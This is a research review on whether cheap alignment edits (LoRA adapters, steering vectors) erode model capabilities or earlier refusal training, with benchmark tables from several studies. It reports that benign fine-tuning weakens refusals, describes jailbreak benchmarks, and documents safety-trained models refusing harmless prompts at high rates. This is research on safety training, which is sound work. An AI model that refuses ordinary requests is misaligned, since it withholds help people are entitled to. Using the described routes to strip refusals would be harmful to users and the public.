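# Do cheap alignment edits silently erode capabilities or earlier safety training?

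## What cheap alignment edits are and what they might damage

A cheap alignment edit changes a language model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. Developers use such edits to make a model refuse dangerous requests, flatter its users less or invent fewer facts. One method is to train a small add-on to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The other is to add a vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. An edit can take minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). Researchers disagree about whether these edits also make the model worse at things it previously did well, and about whether the usual tests would detect the harm.

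### Where capabilities and refusals come from

A chat model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic pretrained the models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* on 400 billion tokens. A model at this stage can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse them.

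Those habits come from post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, and they needed little computing power compared with pretraining.

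Refusal is one of the behaviours that post-training teaches. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "harmless" included politely refusing to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it replied that it could not fulfil the request. Researchers usually measure refusal by how often it fails. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, often when they are worded to get around the refusal. The opposite fault is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Harmful compliance does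 not capture this fault, since a model that refused everything would score zero.

These networks use the same weight matrices for refusing requests and for doing algebra, and further training changes those weights in whatever way lowers the error on the new data. Training only on refusals therefore doesn't penalize a model for getting worse at algebra, nor does training only on algebra penalize it for answering a request for help robbing a bank. Refusals may be more easily damaged than algebra because they rest on far less training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) cites earlier work that attributes such losses to the brittleness of alignment training.

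### Low-rank weight updates

In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, leaves each pretrained weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it, B and A. The model then runs with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, to be much smaller than d or k, and the constant α scales the update. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, the developer can add the update to W, so the edited model runs no slower than the original. Subtracting the update recovers the original model.

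Full fine-tuning of one matrix trains d × k numbers. LoRA trains r × (d + k). For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models of seven or eight billion weights, the counts are these:

| Update | Numbers trained | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the update adds α(a·x)b to the layer's output, so the output moves along b in proportion to how far x points along a. A rank-16 update adds sixteen such terms. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a new task requires has few independent directions even when the matrix has thousands, and their results on GPT-3 supported this. With rank 4 on two kinds of matrix, the file they had to store for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

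Training only a few numbers can still have a large effect, though. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and every entry may be nonzero. The rank limits how many directions the update can use, but not how large the update can be along them.

### Steering vectors

Steering acts on activations. As a model processes a token, it carries a running vector h, the residual stream, from layer to layer. At a chosen layer, steering replaces it with

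h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength (it has no connection with LoRA's α). A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

The usual way to find v is to subtract averages. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions, mostly from evaluation sets that Anthropic had already published, in which one answer shows the behaviour, say sycophancy, and the other shows its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, and recorded the activations at that letter. With N questions,

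v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

where a(·) stands for the recorded activation. Since the two runs differ only in the answer, whatever the question itself contributes largely cancels. An earlier method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate; averaging over hundreds of pairs gives a less noisy direction. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one GPU to compute a vector. With the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, Llama 2 praised a user's plan to eat nothing but dessert, and with the vector subtracted it advised against the plan. Larger strengths made the text visibly worse, so they kept α within a moderate range.

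A developer can apply such a vector while the model runs, as in the dessert example, without changing the weights. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector of the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning, then removes it before anyone uses the model. Suppose the training data contain flattering answers. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the weights towards flattery to fit them. If the added vector already supplies the flattery, training pushes the weights less in that direction, and once the vector is removed the model flatters less than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested part of this account on an "evil" persona. Adding the vector reversed the training signal along the trait's direction. But deleting that component of the signal weakened the protection and did not eliminate it, so the reversal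 is only part of the explanation.

What steering might damage depends on when the developer applies it. Run-time steering has no effect once the developer switches it off, but preventative steering is applied during training, which permanently changes the weights. Preventative steering also tends to be combined with LoRA. Grant and colleagues, for example, did all their fine-tuning with rank-64 adapters.

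### The tests that recur

Six public tests turn up again and again in this literature. The first three measure capability and the rest measure refusal.

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities.
- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, which call for longer reasoning.
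- HarmBench supplies harmful requests together with a classifier that labels the answers, and researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate.
- StrongREJECT is a set of about 310 requests that violate typical usage policies, with a rubric for grading how much real help an answer gives.
- XSTest pairs 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous (how to kill a Python process, for instance, meaning a running program) with 200 unsafe ones.

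The meaning of an XSTest score depends on which half of the test was used. High compliance is good on the safe half, which measures over-refusal, but bad on the unsafe half, where the model should refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe half.

### Two costs, and when a cost is silent

Discussions of side effects often conflate two questions. The first is whether a safety edit reduces capability, for example whether teaching a model to refuse makes it worse at mathematics. The second is whether any later edit weakens the refusals a model has already learned. That edit might be benign fine-tuning, meaning training on ordinary data with no harmful requests or answers, or an attempt to improve behaviour, such as making the model less sycophantic. The answers can differ. LoRA, for example, might preserve a model's mathematical ability during safety training but fail to preserve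 its refusals during training on mathematics.

Damage is silent when the targeted behaviour improves and the usual checks pass, but something that nobody checked gets worse. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sycophantic data and applied preventative steering at a range of strengths. At the strongest setting, sycophancy fell to 28%, from at least 89% without steering. MMLU moved by no more than 2.1 points across the range, and the answers stayed coherent. A developer who checked only these measures would have missed that the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. This is weak evidence of harm, since each setting was run only once and compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts fell slightly.

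Whether damage is silent therefore depends on which checks a laboratory runs. A laboratory that runs only MMLU will miss damage that shows up only on HarmBench. The garbled text that Panickssery and colleagues got from excessive steering was not silent damage, because anyone who read the output could see it.

### From alignment tax to safety tax

People worried that alignment would reduce capability before these methods existed. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant whatever a developer gives up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants. A high tax would tempt developers to skip alignment.

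Early measurements on language models were fairly reassuring. Askell and colleagues found that a long prompt describing a well-behaved assistant lowered the capabilities of small models but left those of large models roughly unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF worsened reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, but they greatly reduced these losses by mixing in further training on pretraining text. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later Anthropic study found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard benchmarks but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) still found losses in a three-billion-parameter model, and merging models worked best of the remedies it compared.

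The question arose again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model on worked reasoning. That training had raised its average accuracy on three hard tests, including MATH-500, from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all the model's weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell to 32.5%, lower than before the reasoning training. Accuracy on MATH-500 alone fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. The model therefore suffered both kinds of damage distinguished above, first to its refusals from the reasoning training and then to its reasoning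 from the refusal training. Standard tests detected both, so neither was silent.

The drop may partly reflect a learned habit of thinking briefly rather than a lost ability to think, because the refusals in the training set came with a short, fixed chain of thought. Training on refusals with long chains of thought lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful questions. Huang and colleagues called this trade-off the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the fall in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if performance holds or rises.

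The result gave another reason to use cheap edits. Full fine-tuning had let every weight change, so training on a thousand refusals could disturb weights the model needed for mathematics. An update confined to a few directions, or a vector that leaves the weights unchanged, should be less likely to harm that ability. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that low-rank training largely avoids this harm in reasoning models, and *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports that preventative steering can suppress a trait with almost no change in MMLU scores. However, Cao and colleagues found weaker refusals in 84 of 138 models after benign fine-tuning, most of which used LoRA. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that steering one behaviour measurably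 shifted another in a third to a half of the pairs tested.

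## The view that low-rank safety training is nearly free

Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax under full fine-tuning, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that this method, rather than safety itself, causes most of the loss. They start from earlier evidence that refusal depends on very few directions inside a model. For example, work on steering vectors indicates that a single direction in the activations can govern whether a model complies. Other researchers had found that the weights most critical to safety also tend to lie in a low-rank subspace.

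Full fine-tuning changes the weights along many more directions than that. To measure the spread, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the intrinsic dimension, also called the stable rank. Any matrix M splits into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. With σ₁ as the largest of these,

intdim(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Researchers fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals and found that the change in weights had an intrinsic dimension of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. A matrix with fifty equally strong directions has an intrinsic dimension of 50, while one with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of only 1.03, even though its rank is 4, because one direction is much stronger than the others. The researchers conjecture that refusal needs few of the directions in the weight change and that the rest cause the loss of reasoning.

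### Rank-1 refusal training in reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made them by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained these models on the refusals that Huang and colleagues had used, each with the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!").

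They fully fine-tuned each model for five epochs (passes through the data) and trained LoRA adapters for ten, at the same learning rate. The adapters had rank 1 and were only in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. After every epoch, they gave the model the StrongREJECT requests and used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They repeated this with BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests in 14 categories. They measured reasoning with the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and the programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP.

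Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but noticeably worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their accuracy close to that of the original models. With LoRA, the 14B model did slightly worse on the programming tasks and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly across the benchmarks. AIME has only 30 problems, so small score changes on it could be noise.

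Full fine-tuning may have reduced programming ability less than its accuracy figures suggest, because those figures also count refusals as failures. The standard test code for the programming tasks begins each of the model's answers with a sentence introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code where it would otherwise often have refused. A model that refuses a harmless programming task scores zero on it, even if it still knows how to write the program.

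They then used the 14B model to look for the smallest update that would work. For each setting, they trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both safety and accuracy.

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA.
- **Type of matrix.** Adding adapters to the attention blocks made little difference. Within an MLP block, an up-projection and a gate widen the token's vector and a down-projection narrows it again. Training the up-projection alone worked about as well as training the whole block, and better on the programming tasks. Training only the down-projection was clearly worse.
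- **Layers.** The model has 48 layers. Training only layers 17 to 32 matched training all of them on AIME and GPQA and fell slightly behind on programming. Sixteen earlier or sixteen later layers did worse.

The layer experiment therefore changed only 16 matrices, each by a rank-1 update.

Other work makes it more plausible that such a small update could restore refusals. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them, and that LoRA adapters on a few layers restored safe behaviour in four reasoning models without compromising their reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*, on just ten refusals. Its average safety score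 across three tests rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% when they used a thousand refusals. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model to recognise harmful requests, so it must already have had that ability. However, the fine-tuning changed all the weights, so the result shows that a model can learn to refuse from a few examples, but not that a low-rank update is enough.

### A linear model of forgetting

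Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of when LoRA should work. They replace the language model with a single matrix W, which multiplies an input to give an output. The matrix has a base task, which stands for reasoning, and a fine-tuning task, which stands for refusal. Each task's input combines a signal of scale s with weak noise of scale σ. The signal lies in that task's own subspace and determines the correct output through a target matrix Θ. The noise lies outside that subspace, and the model should ignore it. They scale both tasks so that a model that always outputs zero has the same average squared error, C, on each. A model with an error of C on a task has therefore learned nothing useful about it.

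The model starts with W = Θ_base and makes no errors on the base task. Its error on the fine-tuning task is

s² × ‖(part of W inside the task's subspace) − Θ_ft‖² + σ² × ‖part of W outside it‖²

The first term penalizes wrong responses to the signal, and the second penalizes any response to the noise. The theory assumes that the two tasks' subspaces are orthogonal, so all of Θ_base lies outside the fine-tuning task's subspace. During fine-tuning, what the model learned from the base task therefore only makes it respond to noise.

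Full fine-tuning can bring both terms to zero. It replaces Θ_base with Θ_ft in the matrix, because the new data provides no training signal to preserve Θ_base. The error on the base task then rises to at least C.

A LoRA update of rank r can change only r directions. Suppose that refusal needs r_ft of them. Provided the fine-tuning signal is strong enough, the best update first uses r_ft directions to learn refusal. It then uses the surplus, Δ = r − r_ft, to erase the Δ strongest directions of the base task, which leaves

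W = Θ_ft + Θ_base − (the Δ strongest directions of Θ_base)

The strongest direction carries a share 1/intdim(Θ_base) of the base task's total squared strength, and no other direction carries more. Erasing Δ directions therefore gives

base-task error ≤ C × Δ / intdim(Θ_base)

plus a term that vanishes as the noise becomes small. If refusal needs one direction and a developer chooses r = 5, the surplus is 4. With an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is 4/118.5, or about 3% of C. With 15.5 it is about 26%. The same sum for other ranks gives:

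| LoRA rank | Surplus rank | Bound at intrinsic dimension 15.5 | Bound at intrinsic dimension 118.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% of C | 0% of C |
| 5 | 4 | 26% of C | 3% of C |
| 16 | 15 | 97% of C | 13% of C |

The two intrinsic dimensions come from simulations in which Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the rank and looked for values that kept the error on both tasks at or below 0.05. A wide range of ranks worked when the intrinsic dimension was 118.5, only a narrow range worked at 15.5, and none worked at 1.2.

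If the rank is too small, the update can't fully learn the fine-tuning task. The error on that task is at least C × (1 − r / intdim(Θ_ft)), so if refusal had an intrinsic dimension of 20, a rank-5 update would leave at least 75% of the error. In this theory, LoRA works when the new task is simple and the old capability is complex.

That conclusion depends in good part on the orthogonality assumption. If Θ_ft occupies directions that the base task's signal never uses, learning refusal harms the base task almost not at all, and only surplus rank can do real damage. But a language model may well use the same features to recognize a request for a nerve agent and to answer a chemistry exam question. An update along such a shared direction could hurt the base task even without surplus rank, and the bound does not cover that case.

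The theory also describes training that runs to convergence. In its formula for full fine-tuning, each step multiplies the base-task weights by 1 − 2ησ², where η is the learning rate. When the noise is weak, that factor is close to 1, so the weights are erased slowly, and five epochs of real training might end long before the erasure is complete. Full fine-tuning did damage the real models, but perhaps through shared directions, which the theory excludes.

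They also did not measure the intrinsic dimension of reasoning, which they infer to be high because reasoning is complex. They tested this inference indirectly on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, where the capability to preserve was following instructions on short reading and commonsense tasks. If that capability is simpler than reasoning, LoRA should protect it less well, and LoRA did fail to give a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. This result fits the theory, but the model was also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model they tested, so its size could be the reason instead.

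### Safety patches for chat models

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments on chat models, with better results for LoRA. Developers who fully fine-tune a model for safety usually mix in general-purpose examples to preserve its other abilities, and then have to search for the right mixture. Mou and colleagues wanted to avoid this costly process. When they varied the proportion, more general data preserved more capability but left the model easier to jailbreak.

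They trained three chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. They compared full fine-tuning on these data alone, full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples added, and LoRA on the safety data alone. The main test was WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that hide harmful requests inside role-play and other fictional framings. They also ran MT-Bench, in which another model marks open-ended conversations out of ten. Attack success, MMLU and MATH-500 are percentages here:

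| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
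| Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 5.83 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 6.20 |

On Qwen, LoRA lowered attack success from 40.05% to 7.80% and the MATH-500 score by one point, or five problems. It beat full fine-tuning on mixed data on every measure. Llama did about as well. Mistral lost more capability, with drops of 6% of its MMLU score and 5% of its MT-Bench score. On a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, LoRA lowered the MATH-500 score from 74.8 to 71.0, while full fine-tuning on safety data alone lowered it to 59.4.

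Guessing among MMLU's four options would earn about 25%, so the collapsed scores of 9.34% and 6.25% cannot come from forgotten knowledge alone. Mou and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it began with the right letter. When they read the fully fine-tuned models' output, they found that the models often refused harmless instructions. These models had largely stopped answering the questions. The strict marking may also have underrated the original Llama, whose score rose nine points after training on mixed data.

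These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that LoRA protects reasoning models in particular. All four models were ordinary chat models, like the one on which Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw LoRA fail. Perhaps MMLU and MATH-500 draw on more complex abilities than the short language tasks in their test. If so, intrinsic dimension depends on which abilities the developer wants to preserve and can't be inferred from the type of model.

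Mou and colleagues also found that very small ranks reduced general performance slightly more and that very large ones weakened the safety gain. Their best result on the 14B model came at rank 16. The linear theory predicts the opposite, since surplus rank should harm the base task and leave refusal intact. The effects were small, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

Mou and colleagues explain their results by the angle between the update and the original weights. For each weight matrix, they measured the overlap between the eight input directions that the original matrix amplifies most and the eight that its update amplifies most. The largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, but they changed the model's activations less on harmless prompts and more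 on jailbreaks, which is what a developer would want.

However, eight directions out of several thousand are a small sample, and a matrix's weaker directions also affect its output. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to use the same idea to improve LoRA. They removed the part of a trained update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. Safety dropped, so they scaled up the remainder. Results improved somewhat on AIME and GPQA and were mixed on programming. If overlap were the main source of damage, removing it should have helped more consistently, although LoRA had left little damage to repair.

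Low rank alone was not enough to preserve general performance. Mou and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples. Both harmed Llama's general performance more than the safety adapter did, and both overlapped more with the original weights. Refusal seems unusually easy to add.

The experiment closest to how a company might use LoRA is a test of repeated "safety patches". Developers tend to alternate between finding new jailbreaks and training against them, and small costs could add up over many rounds. Mou and colleagues split the 15 types of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and trained one more LoRA patch for each group in turn:

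| Patches applied | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.05 | 71.2 | 18.30 | 54.48 |
| 1 | 32.55 | 71.2 | 10.80 | 54.06 |
| 2 | 21.70 | 70.4 | 5.75 | 53.54 |
| 3 | 14.55 | 70.2 | 1.50 | 53.70 |

Safety improved with every patch, and the capability scores barely changed. Llama's MT-Bench score fell slightly each time, from 7.43 to 7.16 overall. Patching in stages also left both models easier to jailbreak than training on all 15 types at once, which had reduced attack success to 7.80% and 0.45%.

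The comparison with full fine-tuning is less informative because Mou and colleagues changed the training objective as well as the rank. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) for the full fine-tuning arm, which trains a model to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one. After three rounds, Llama's MMLU score fell to 44.65, while Qwen's scores held up about as well as they had under LoRA. Llama's loss therefore cannot be attributed to full fine-tuning alone. Three rounds against a fixed list of attacks is also a mild test, and Mou and colleagues note that real attackers would keep inventing new ones.

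### Less forgetting or less learning

An update can preserve a model's abilities simply because it has little effect. In the clearest example, Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same set of refusals that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. Full fine-tuning cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rank-16 QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision, accuracy was 58.0%, but the average safety score stayed at 38.3%.

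The original refusals probably didn't fail for lack of capacity. When Xie and colleagues had the model restate them in its own words and trained on those versions, QLoRA at the same rank brought safety to 98.7% and left reasoning at 59.2%. This is some of the best evidence that safety training can cause little loss of capability, but the result depended on the data as much as on the rank. The original refusals may have had no effect because the learning rate was a fifth of the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman used.

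The main comparison, on Qwen2.5-7B, has a milder form of the problem, because full fine-tuning reduced attack success to 0.05% and LoRA only to 7.80%. Some of LoRA's ten-point lead on MATH-500 may exist because full fine-tuning reduced attack success further. Mou and colleagues did not stop full fine-tuning when it matched LoRA's safety. The Llama comparison is fairer because the two methods' attack success rates were 0.05% and 0.45%, and LoRA still kept 13 more points on MATH-500. This is good evidence that LoRA has a real advantage in at least one model.

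LoRA and full fine-tuning made the reasoning models comparably safe, but the choice of learning rate may have favoured LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both. Mou and colleagues used one-fiftieth of that for full fine-tuning, because they had found that high rates tend to cause severe forgetting, and a rate ten times higher for LoRA, which otherwise learned slowly. A lower rate might have preserved some of the reasoning ability lost in full fine-tuning, but probably not all of it, since Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.8 points on MATH-500 even at the low rate. Neither design can show whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both have learned the same amount.

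### Harmless requests that look harmful

Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreak tests because, they say, jailbreaks usually call for other defences, such as input filters. Their safety scores therefore apply only to plainly worded requests. Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks extensively, but not on reasoning models. Xie and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Their QLoRA model, trained on reworded refusals, responded safely to 97.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts they used.

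The more serious omission is over-refusal, which neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues benchmarked. Both noticed it in fully fine-tuned models but did not measure whether LoRA caused it too. LoRA's steady scores on mathematics, programming and conversation show that the models do not refuse everything. The scores are weak evidence about whether the models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because tasks such as competition problems do not resemble jailbreaks.

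The training data may be causing the excess refusals. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on the safe prompts in XSTest. The original model refused none of them, but it refused about half after full fine-tuning on the refusals that Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used. That training set contains no harmless requests with helpful answers, so nothing in it discourages a model from refusing too much.

Low-rank safety training can still make models refuse many more harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for two Llama chat models, with eight and three billion parameters. They used jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, much as Mou and colleagues had done. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. But refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose from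 14–22% to 74–94%, and refusals of ordinary prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%.

Gupta and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts. Refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts rose by no more than ten points, and refusals of ordinary ones hardly changed, so the damage came mainly from the one-sided data, not from LoRA itself. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selectively, reports a similar pattern. Across 30 combinations of six models and five categories of harm, rank-32 adapters trained only on refusals rejected 93–100% of harmful prompts and 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. That training was a baseline for a rival method, so the researchers had little incentive to tune it well, but the upper end of the range is extreme.

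How far this applies to Mou and colleagues' models is uncertain. Their MT-Bench scores make it unlikely that the models refused a third or more of ordinary prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks could still have risen without affecting any score they reported. The WildJailbreak set they used contains such prompts, but they reported only how often the models gave unsafe answers.

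The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples to the training data. When Gupta and colleagues mixed in an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts with helpful answers, refusals of such prompts fell to 30–51% in the larger model and 52–72% in the smaller one, but attack success rose by two to six points. Both models still refused more of these harmless prompts than they had before safety training. The remedy also requires searching for a good data mixture, which Mou and colleagues had hoped LoRA would make unnecessary.

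## The view that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Even if low-rank training adds refusals with little compute, developers often fine-tune a safe model again for some other purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful grade, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful might work against its refusals, but they did not test either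 explanation.

### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment, mostly with LoRA, to simulate a company fine-tuning a chat model on a customer's data. They tested eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They used five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions (about programming, in Code-Alpaca's case), while GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) each cover one narrow task.

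For every pairing of model and dataset, the researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention matrices for 200 steps (1,600 examples), using three random seeds, which produced 120 models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three general datasets with three seeds each, which produced another 18. Each model responded to 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged whether it had complied. A second judge agreed with the first on 98.7% of the responses from the LoRA models, excluding those from the mixture-of-experts model.

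The table gives harmful compliance in percent, as a range over datasets and seeds:

| Model and method | Before | After general instructions | After mathematics or medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, LoRA | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 0.3–35.8 |
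| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts), LoRA | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | not run |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | not run |

Cao and colleagues counted a refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. Refusals weakened in 81 of the 90 runs on general instructions but in only 3 of the 48 runs on mathematics or medicine. In LoRA runs on the seven ordinary models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, by a median of 22 points, while Dolly did so in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The three mathematics or medicine runs that weakened refusals all trained OLMo-2-13B on GSM8K, and compliance rose from 1% to between 24% and 36%, so developers can't assume that mathematics data are safe for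 every model.

Harmful compliance also varied with the random seed. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca with three seeds, the rates were 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. Across all pairings of model and dataset, the median gap between the highest and lowest seed was 5 points. The 3.7-point rise in attack success that Tang and colleagues found under preventative steering is smaller than that median gap.

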